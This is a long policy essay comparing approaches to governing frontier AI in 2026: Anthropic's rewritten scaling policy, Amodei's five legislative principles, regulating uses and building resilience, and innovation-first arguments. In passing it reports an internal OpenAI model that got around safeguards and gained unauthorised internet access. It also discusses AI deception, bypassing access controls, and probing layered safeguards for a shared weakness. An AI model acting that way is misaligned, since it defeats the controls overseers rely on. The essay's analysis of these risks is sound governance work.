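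### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause. For AI research, the main changes were these:

| | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Fitting two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| Safeguard due | A case that the company has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Work towards the goals in a public safety roadmap |
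| If the safeguard is not ready | A pause, subject to an escape clause | Anthropic may pause but has not promised to |

The old policy had used the doubling of progress as a second, higher threshold, so the rewrite removed the lower one. It also turned some of Anthropic's commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. One is security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, which Anthropic will now adopt only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In exchange, the company promised a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models and any internal models that pose significant further risks, and explains why it decided to go ahead.

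Anthropic mainly argued that the risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would lead the field and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

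In the second version of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. This escape clause makes it harder to say how much Anthropic gave up by dropping its promise to pause. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, but they still consider dropping the promise a loss, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and a real pause would have been a credible warning. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending deployment will not have the same effect.

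### Five principles for legislation

If competition prevents a company from keeping a promise to pause, it makes sense to ask governments to bind every company at once. In September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries with their governments' support, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. In November he set out five principles for legislation. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a two-part commentary on the second essay, explains what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

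1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess each frontier model when training or internal use begins, because an unreleased model can also go wrong or be stolen. They would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run, through a defined procedure.
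3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with access like an employee's would check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with a qualified agency free to lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The agency would block the training or deployment of models that reached capability thresholds without matching safety and security.

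In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a limit on computing power only slows it down. Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, even where no harm is imminent. Amodei is therefore closer to the licensing that Bengio and colleagues want than his rejection of a pause might suggest. They still differ over who has the burden of proof, since Amodei expects development to continue unless an agency finds the safeguards inadequate.

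Of the five ideas, the waiting period is the one a chief executive has taken up most recently, though researchers had discussed something like it before. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested adding speed limits to company scaling policies and having a responsible third party approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. A waiting period puts time between one acceleration and the next, but the resulting delay may be modest because research continues with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

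Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Parekh reports that Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, is moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and security, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers. Amodei notes that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

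### Support from other companies

Employees of several companies had asked for a way to slow down before Amodei's first essay. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter now has 1,171 signatories, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warn that once companies automate AI research, capability could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. They do not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

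OpenAI's leaders took a similar view on the day of Amodei's second essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. But according to Parekh, Altman and Brockman proposed no waiting period or means of enforcement.

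Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft argues that these models may have new abilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that are especially useful for testing them.

Microsoft also wants graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. People could continue to direct research with AI's help, but restrictions would tighten as the systems became more autonomous and capable. Legislators would give governments powers in advance, from demanding information and further testing to restricting computing power. A government would control this if-then commitment, so a company could not withdraw it when a competitor caught up.

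### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. This could plausibly happen because a rich company can pay for tests, evaluators and risk reports more easily than a newcomer, and rules that copy the leader's existing practices cost the leader almost nothing.

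Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, made the charge in more detail after the first essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and had not been worried enough to delay listing its shares. He objects that Amodei wanted the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic had already adopted. He also expects evaluators without government power behind them to be outmatched or to end up working for the companies they check. Scientific American reports that sceptics had seen a business strategy in an earlier proposal, which Anthropic made days after confidentially filing to list its shares.

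The proposal in the November essay addresses part of this. It exempts companies well behind the frontier and would let a government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he says that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company using regulation to shield itself would have good reason to ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both, although he criticizes much else in the essay.

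The exemption for smaller companies is a less complete answer, because it ends when a newcomer becomes a serious competitor. Broad industry support does not settle the matter either, since established companies may share an interest in the same rules. Microsoft, for example, wants governments to build on the industry's existing standards and use its expertise from the start, though public authorities would keep the final say.

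Amodei says the leader should set the pace because a leader has more influence. He calls this a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence to improve standards, although Amodei concedes that it could improve them to some extent from second place. It seems to me, however, that the legislation should be judged instead by whether an agency could refuse the leading company. Until a law gives an agency that power, Karpf's complaint about voluntary oversight still applies.

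### Thresholds that move

Supporters of a halt object that developers move their thresholds when they reach them. The timing of Anthropic's rewrite supports this objection. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower threshold for AI research. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and the commitment to produce an affirmative case. In May, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new version better matched the threat it was concerned about.

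Häggström makes the same complaint about the waiting period. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50, but after the second he thinks 85 is more accurate. If six more generations of Claude led to a system that nobody could stop, the 14-day waiting periods would add up to 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not its competitors do the same.

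Williams and Freund defend the rewrite, though they initially reacted negatively. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it will not follow in practice, and they note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. Some revision is also unavoidable because early definitions are crude. For example, the doubling in the new threshold could mean twice the progress in capability or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in capability, which is probably the higher bar, since researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computing power.

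These replies explain why the thresholds moved, but they also support the objectors' main point, that a company will not hold itself to an expensive threshold while its competitors go ahead. The same pressure would undermine a voluntary halt, so a government would have to enforce either a halt or pacing. Under pacing, officials would still have to decide whether each model had crossed a threshold, and companies could dispute every decision. Anthropic's current threshold may soon require such a decision. METR found that AI help had nearly doubled the company's rate of improvement, which is close to the doubling described in its policy, although the two may use different baselines. If Anthropic declares that a model has reached the threshold, its policy commits it to pursue the goals in its roadmap but lets it keep training.

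## The case for regulating uses and strengthening society

Governments could avoid many of these disputes over thresholds by regulating how people use AI instead of how capable a model is. A hospital reading X-rays, a bank refusing loans and a scammer writing emails may all use the same model, but they create different dangers. Supporters of this approach would write separate rules for such uses and strengthen society's defences.

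Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for regulating uses and strengthening society in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society over decades, as other normal technologies such as electricity and the internet did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

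### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control depends on separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A model may be capable of filling in a bank transfer correctly, but it has the power to empty a company's account only if someone connects it to the bank and lets it make payments by itself. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence expect power to follow, so they think safety depends on giving the system the right goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would limit its power.

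Engineers already have ways to do this. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs, so the model at the bank could prepare payments but not send them. A circuit breaker would freeze the account if payments passed a fixed total. A delay before each payment became final would give a clerk time to cancel it. These controls work even if the model has bad aims, as long as it cannot bypass them.

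Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of misuse, which they would counter mainly with spam filters, browsers that block fake websites and staff training. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a swindler, so a developer who trains the model to refuse will either block honest users or miss criminals.

The events of 2026 count against part of this argument. The internal OpenAI model that gained unauthorised internet access got around its controls before release. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This can still be true if deployment includes a company's own use of an unreleased model, but regulators would then have to look inside the company, as Amodei proposes. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, considers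 technical progress on alignment urgent. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose that research, but they regard deception by models as an engineering problem that other AI tools can help detect.

### How fast AI is spreading

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because, after a new capability appears, developers have to build products around it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners rearranged the buildings around production lines. Progress is even slower when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads.

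Having access to a product is also different from using it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems and conclude that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this comparison because it ignores how many hours people spend using AI and how much more it cost to try a computer.

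Business surveys mostly support them. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, though the share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, little changed from its previous survey. The effect could still have grown at companies that already had one.

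Jobs have changed less than many people feared. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes a Census Bureau study of late 2025 and early 2026. Two-thirds of the firms using AI mainly used it to assist with tasks, and only 2 percent reported job cuts. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that employers have attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023. That averages about 5,000 a month, but October 2026 had only about 1,200. Marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology have been affected most. Goldman Sachs, which compiled the figures, thinks the wave of layoffs is only delayed, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

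Capability has moved much faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as judged by reviewers. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

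That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, but the prediction of slow spread could still be right, because a company can choose not to use an agent that could do its work. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that their timelines did not depend on AI capability levelling off. The rise does weaken their argument that tests exaggerate how useful AI is because the easiest tasks to score are the least like professional work. They had in mind tests such as the bar exam, while the index uses projects that clients paid for.

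Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

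A mathematics score is weak evidence of adoption, but Todd also examined revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Customers spending that much are probably using the products. The money may come largely from heavy users such as software companies, which would fit the high rate of adoption in computing. The evidence therefore supports slow change across the economy, but not in every industry.

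AI that speeds up AI research could upset the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI became able to improve itself. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" something of that kind happens. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had made measuring self-improvement part of a new research organisation's agenda (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first tests, AI agents did open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers rejected. The three researchers still expect people and organisations to set the pace of social change.

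### Resilience or limits on who may build

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models. They think such limits would fail because many organisations know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper. Limits could also make society more fragile. If most applications relied on a few companies' models, one flaw could affect them all, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

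In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson disagreed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepts that AI may change jobs slowly but considers its dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies sell. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it targets undemonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They would allow such measures only with a stronger justification.

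They also doubt that restrictions would gain much time, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Nuclear controls worked better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Scher and colleagues think AI chips could be controlled in a similar way, though both sides recognise that better algorithms would make chip controls less effective.

Some measures help whichever side is right about superintelligence, while others help in one case and do damage in the other:

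| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, early warning, defences against known risks | Helps | Helps |
| Open-weight models, several competing regulators | Helps by spreading power | Could make control harder |
| Licences that leave a few developers | Concentrates power and creates shared weaknesses | Could help contain a dangerous system |

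Narayanan and Kapoor reject using probabilities to choose between these measures. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record, and estimates of its probability often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. The measures in the top row meet this standard, but promoting open-weight models does not, because nobody can recall the parameters once people have downloaded them. They would still promote open models, but cautiously, and be ready to change course.

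### Harm that is already happening

Researchers who study the harm that algorithms do today also want to regulate uses. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for an AI pause with their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. They argued that harm comes from the people and companies deploying automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative working conditions.

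In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and other colleagues had earlier proposed making training data more transparent by having dataset creators record why and how they collected the data, whom it describes and which uses it suits. An employer buying a hiring system could then discover, for instance, that most of its training examples came from one country.

People also need redress for wrong algorithmic decisions. From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly over the year and demanded money back from people whose earnings had varied. Recipients had to disprove the debts. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The scheme relied on simple arithmetic, so limits on AI capability would not have prevented it. Its victims needed an explanation of how officials had calculated their debts, a quick appeal to someone who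 could cancel them, and compensation.

Narayanan and Kapoor share many of these concerns. They think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophe. According to a discussion of their essay in the legal review Jotwell, the essay's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, so a company that cited it against such laws would be misusing it.

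The two groups differ most over adoption. Kapoor and his colleagues want institutions to change so that AI's benefits can spread, and they criticise protecting existing professions for their own sake, for example by banning legal advice from AI. Many critics of present harms want schools, employers and public agencies to be free to refuse AI. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, rejects even the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

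They also differ over how broad the rules should be. Narayanan and Kapoor think it may be a mistake to classify a whole field such as hiring or welfare as high-risk, because an office might use AI to reject applicants or only to read scanned forms. Narrower categories would exempt harmless uses, but they would also make it easier for an agency to argue that its system falls outside the rules, which is a serious drawback for someone trying to appeal.

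### How the instruments would work

Under sector rules, the agency that already oversees an activity also oversees AI in it. US regulators of self-driving cars set standards, collected evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains the difference, though they compare only four companies. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the free-market think tank AEI, also favours rules for specific applications over general ones, so the idea has support beyond critics of the industry. The main gap in sector rules is that some uses, such as AI companions, have no obvious regulator.

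Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. Under a fault rule, a patient whom an AI system misdiagnosed would have to show that the hospital or developer had been careless. Under strict liability, the hospital or developer would pay even if it had been careful. Under a presumption of fault, it would pay unless it could show that it had taken proper care. All three rules depend on tracing the harm to its cause, which is fairly easy after a car crash but very hard when a teenager becomes depressed after years of watching recommended videos.

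Incident reporting helps regulators notice a pattern of failures before it leads to a disaster. If one hospital reports that a system missed a tumour, the cause may be bad luck, but similar reports from ten hospitals suggest a defect. The AI Incident Database collects cases from news reports, so it misses failures that no journalist heard about. A legal duty to report would fill some of that gap, and protection for whistleblowers would help expose companies that ignored the duty.

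Defensive investment means finding and repairing weaknesses before attackers use them. In cybersecurity, defenders search software for flaws, the maker writes a patch, and users install it. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it crashes, have long found flaws faster than people can. Attackers can use fuzzers too, but defenders gained more because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want to pay outsiders who report flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, as technology companies already do. They also want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological attacks, including those by attackers who never use AI.

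Slow adoption puts defenders at a disadvantage. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use a new capability without reorganising a company, but a hospital has to find staff, money and a safe time to update its machines. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation plans to fund security for organisations that cannot easily pay for it. Developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave only selected organisations access to a model with strong hacking abilities through its Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such temporary limits on access may help in the short run.

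The larger difficulty is political, because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at this. A president acting alone can more easily restrict a few companies. If governments neglect the slower work of building resilience, a head start of a few months will do little to help a hospital that takes a year to install a patch.

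## The case for innovation first

Supporters of innovation first also prefer regulating uses to regulating models, but they would regulate less often. They think developers should be free to build and release AI systems without permission, and governments should respond to particular harms as they appear, through the courts, existing agencies or narrow new laws. They accept that AI will hurt some people, but they believe a society that lets people try things will find and repair harms sooner than one that tries to predict them, and will be richer and healthier.

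### The proactionary principle and permissionless innovation

The philosopher Max More drafted *The Proactionary Principle* in 2004 for the Extropy Institute, a group that hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. His principle reverses the burden of proof in the Wingspread statement, so that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must show that the harm is severe and reasonably probable, and must count the benefits that would be lost. He would deal with most side effects by compensating people and repairing the damage.

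More's principle is less absolute than it sounds. The revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), requires officials to revisit each decision once conditions may have changed. It ranks irreversible harms above temporary ones, immediate threats above distant ones, and more certain threats above less certain ones. These priorities conflict for a permanent loss of control over AI, which would be irreversible but is uncertain, and More doesn't explain how to resolve the conflict.

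Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the best-known defender of permissionless innovation, the idea that people should not need approval before they create something. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he describes precaution as the "mother, may I" approach. He makes an exception to permissionless innovation for technologies that pose a concrete, near-term threat, according to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that, for AI, he would have the government enforce existing laws and encourage "soft law", such as industry standards that no court enforces.

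Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin applied similar ideas to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank. They argue that most innovations are beneficial and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should regulate only if the harm is more than minor and markets, courts and existing laws are unlikely to contain it. They would also hold AI to the same standard as people. For example, a self-driving car would have to be safer than a human driver, not perfectly safe.

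More recent arguments concern bans on the most powerful systems. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman object that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. This is a serious objection to any ban strict enough to work, including the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

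More now argues that holding back AI development could itself be deadly. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he told an online debate in January that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that artificial general intelligence could help to prevent it. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such an AI is to slow ageing and how much sooner it would do so without restrictions.

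### Why freedom might work better than permission

The argument begins with benefits that people lose without knowing it. If a regulator delays a good medicine, the patients it would have saved die of their disease, and their families never learn that a cure was possible. Econlib (2007), commenting on More's principle, treats this unseen loss of progress as just as real as visible losses. Sunstein's objection to precaution rests on the same point.

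Second, officials have more reason to fear approving something harmful than blocking something useful. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, whereas hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. Public pressure can offset this imbalance, as it did in the late 1980s, when AIDS patients protested against slow approvals and the FDA sped them up. But those patients knew which drugs they were waiting for, and people who would benefit from an AI system that nobody has built yet cannot organise in the same way.

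Third, early rules preserve the methods of their time. In 2013 Washington, D.C. required every self-driving car to have a licensed driver ready to take over. ITIF accepts that this may have been reasonable for the technology then available, but points out that it excludes disabled people who cannot drive, even if the car no longer needs a driver. California also required a driver in 2014, but dropped the requirement in 2018 as the technology improved. An early rule therefore does little lasting damage if legislators later change it.

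Even without regulatory capture, rules also tend to favour large firms, which can more easily afford to comply. ITIF reports that the European Union's data protection law cut the market share of small online advertising firms by 30 percent. This supports the claim that rules can weaken competition, but it does not show that the public lost overall, since the law was meant to protect people's data.

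Finally, trial and error can reveal harms that forecasters miss. *The rise of AI: beware binary thinking* (2023) quotes More's complaint that precautionary regulation "reduces learning" by forbidding trial and error. A company may test a chatbot on thousands of questions, but millions of users will soon ask it something that no tester imagined. Bengio and colleagues treat these late discoveries as a reason for caution, but More could take them as a reason to release systems early, while they are still too weak for their mistakes to do much harm.

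The last step, learning, matters most because it alone explains how a society that doesn't require prior approval would become safer. The other steps show that precaution has significant drawbacks and that officials may choose too much of it.

### Too much caution and too little

People who favour innovation first often cite nuclear power as an example of excessive caution. Reactors became cheaper and spread quickly until the late 1960s and 1970s, when costs began to rise and construction stalled. In 2017 the Australian researcher Peter Lang estimated that if the early trends had continued, nuclear power would have replaced enough coal and gas to prevent up to 9.5 million deaths, mostly from air pollution. This is an upper estimate, and it assumes that a few years of rapid growth would have continued for several decades. Regulation was also only one cause of the slowdown, along with high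 interest rates, slower growth in electricity demand and badly managed projects.

Germany provides firmer evidence because the change was sudden. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government closed several reactors and set dates to close the rest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that fossil-fuel power stations replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. But people who favour innovation first disagree about whether precaution over nuclear power, their standard example, was a mistake. Castro and McLaughlin, who are among them, say it "makes sense" because an error could be catastrophic.

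Medicines are a more mixed case. In 1962 the United States began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from roughly 40 a year before the law to 16 a year afterwards, though some of the decline had begun earlier. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that the heart drug practolol would save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors could prescribe it, but American doctors could not. Practolol later proved to damage some patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Safer drugs of the same type went on to save many heart patients, so the delay probably led to avoidable deaths, but faster approval might have exposed Americans to practolol.

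Leaded petrol shows how much harm waiting for proof can do. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, and several public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research, which the industry then largely funded and controlled. Regulators did not begin to phase out lead until the 1970s. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 points each on average.

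The public had half a century to discover this error through experience. But lawsuits could not stop the harm, because lead affected nearly everyone slightly and its victims could not detect it. No family could show that petrol, rather than old paint or bad luck, had made a child slower at school.

### What the history says about AI

These cases show that both mistakes can kill many people, but not which is more common, because each side picks the examples that suit it. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner studied the question more systematically for the European Environment Agency in 2013. Of the 88 supposed false alarms they examined, they found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a risk that turned out not to exist. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still unsure. This is evidence against the claim that regulators constantly chase imaginary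 dangers. But it does little to settle whether they over-regulate real ones, which is what supporters of nuclear power complain about.

The nuclear example applies best to AI systems that have a known alternative. Researchers can compare deaths from reactors with deaths from coal, just as they can compare a self-driving car with human drivers or a diagnostic system with doctors. A frontier model that people will use in thousands of ways has no such alternative. Leaded petrol is a closer analogy for harms that build up slowly, such as the effects of years of recommended videos.

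None of these cases helps to estimate the chance of an AI takeover. Reactors and petrol additives do not pursue goals or resist removal.

### Sandboxes, sunset clauses and enforcement after harm

A regulatory sandbox is one of three tools meant to keep the benefits of trial and error while limiting the damage. It lets a company test a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016. A company with an AI system for financial advice might, for example, offer it to 500 customers for six months, promise to compensate anyone who loses money through bad advice, and report every complaint. The regulator would then decide whether to allow a wider launch, and on what terms.

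Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies that entered the British sandbox later raised about 15 percent more capital. The finding suggests sandboxes help new companies, but it does not show whether customers were safer. The customer limit also works only if harm stays among the customers, so it would do little to contain a model that could attack other people's computers.

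A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It is a stricter form of More's trigger, because doing nothing ends the rule instead of preserving it. Utah's 2024 AI law requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI. It was due to expire after a year, but legislators extended it to 2027. A sunset clause is most useful if someone collects evidence on the law's effects before the deadline. Otherwise, legislators may renew a bad law out of habit or let a good one lapse because they are busy.

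Enforcement after harm leaves companies free to act but penalises carelessness. In ITIF's version, which it calls algorithmic accountability, a regulator investigating a bank's unfair loan refusals would ask whether the refusals injured anyone, whether the bank had adequate controls to check that its system worked as intended, and whether it corrected the harm once it found out. Penalties would rise with the bank's negligence and the severity of the injury, and a company that broke a technical rule without hurting anyone would pay little or nothing.

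ITIF would hold the operator, here the bank, responsible rather than the developer, because the operator decides how to use the system. This makes sense when the bank sets the rules for approving loans, but it makes less sense when a hidden flaw in the developer's model affects a hundred banks, none of which could have found it.

### The voluntary American commitments

The United States chose self-regulation for frontier models in September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan with the White House that centres on internal controls and independent audits.

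The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI qualified approval. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This criticism is hard to dismiss, because a company that chooses what its auditors examine can keep them away from its worst problems.

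Cato does not oppose all legislation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law could help both consumers and industry if it replaced the patchwork of state rules. After the November elections, he wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that there was an opening for light-touch legislation, because any bill would have to survive a possible presidential veto.

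### Errors that people can survive

Trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it and can correct it. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, expecting an explosion of 6 megatons. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the explosion reached 15 megatons and more than a thousand people suffered serious exposure to radiation. The test revealed a mistake in the forecast, but many of the people exposed had no say in the experiment.

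*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes a similar case in AI from the summer of 2026, when badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved were unreleased, so a policy of waiting for products to cause harm would have started too late. The victims were not customers who had accepted a risk. But the attacks did not cause a catastrophe, and they exposed weaknesses that developers can now repair. They are evidence that developers can still learn about AI through trial and error, and that they currently make outsiders bear some of the harm.

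Supporters of innovation first reasonably reply that critics must show, for each harm, that people could not survive or correct it. A bank can reverse a wrongful loan refusal, and a court can compensate the applicant. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its website but cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. No court could repair the damage from a pandemic that someone used AI to start. Treating all of these as "AI risk" would subject loan applications to precautions meant for pandemics.

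In the January debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, which would leave no one to learn from the mistake. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to a demand for perfect safety. If three layers each miss one dangerous action in ten and fail independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three miss the same actions, one in ten still gets through. Layers therefore protect well against accidents, but less well against a system that can look for a weakness they share.

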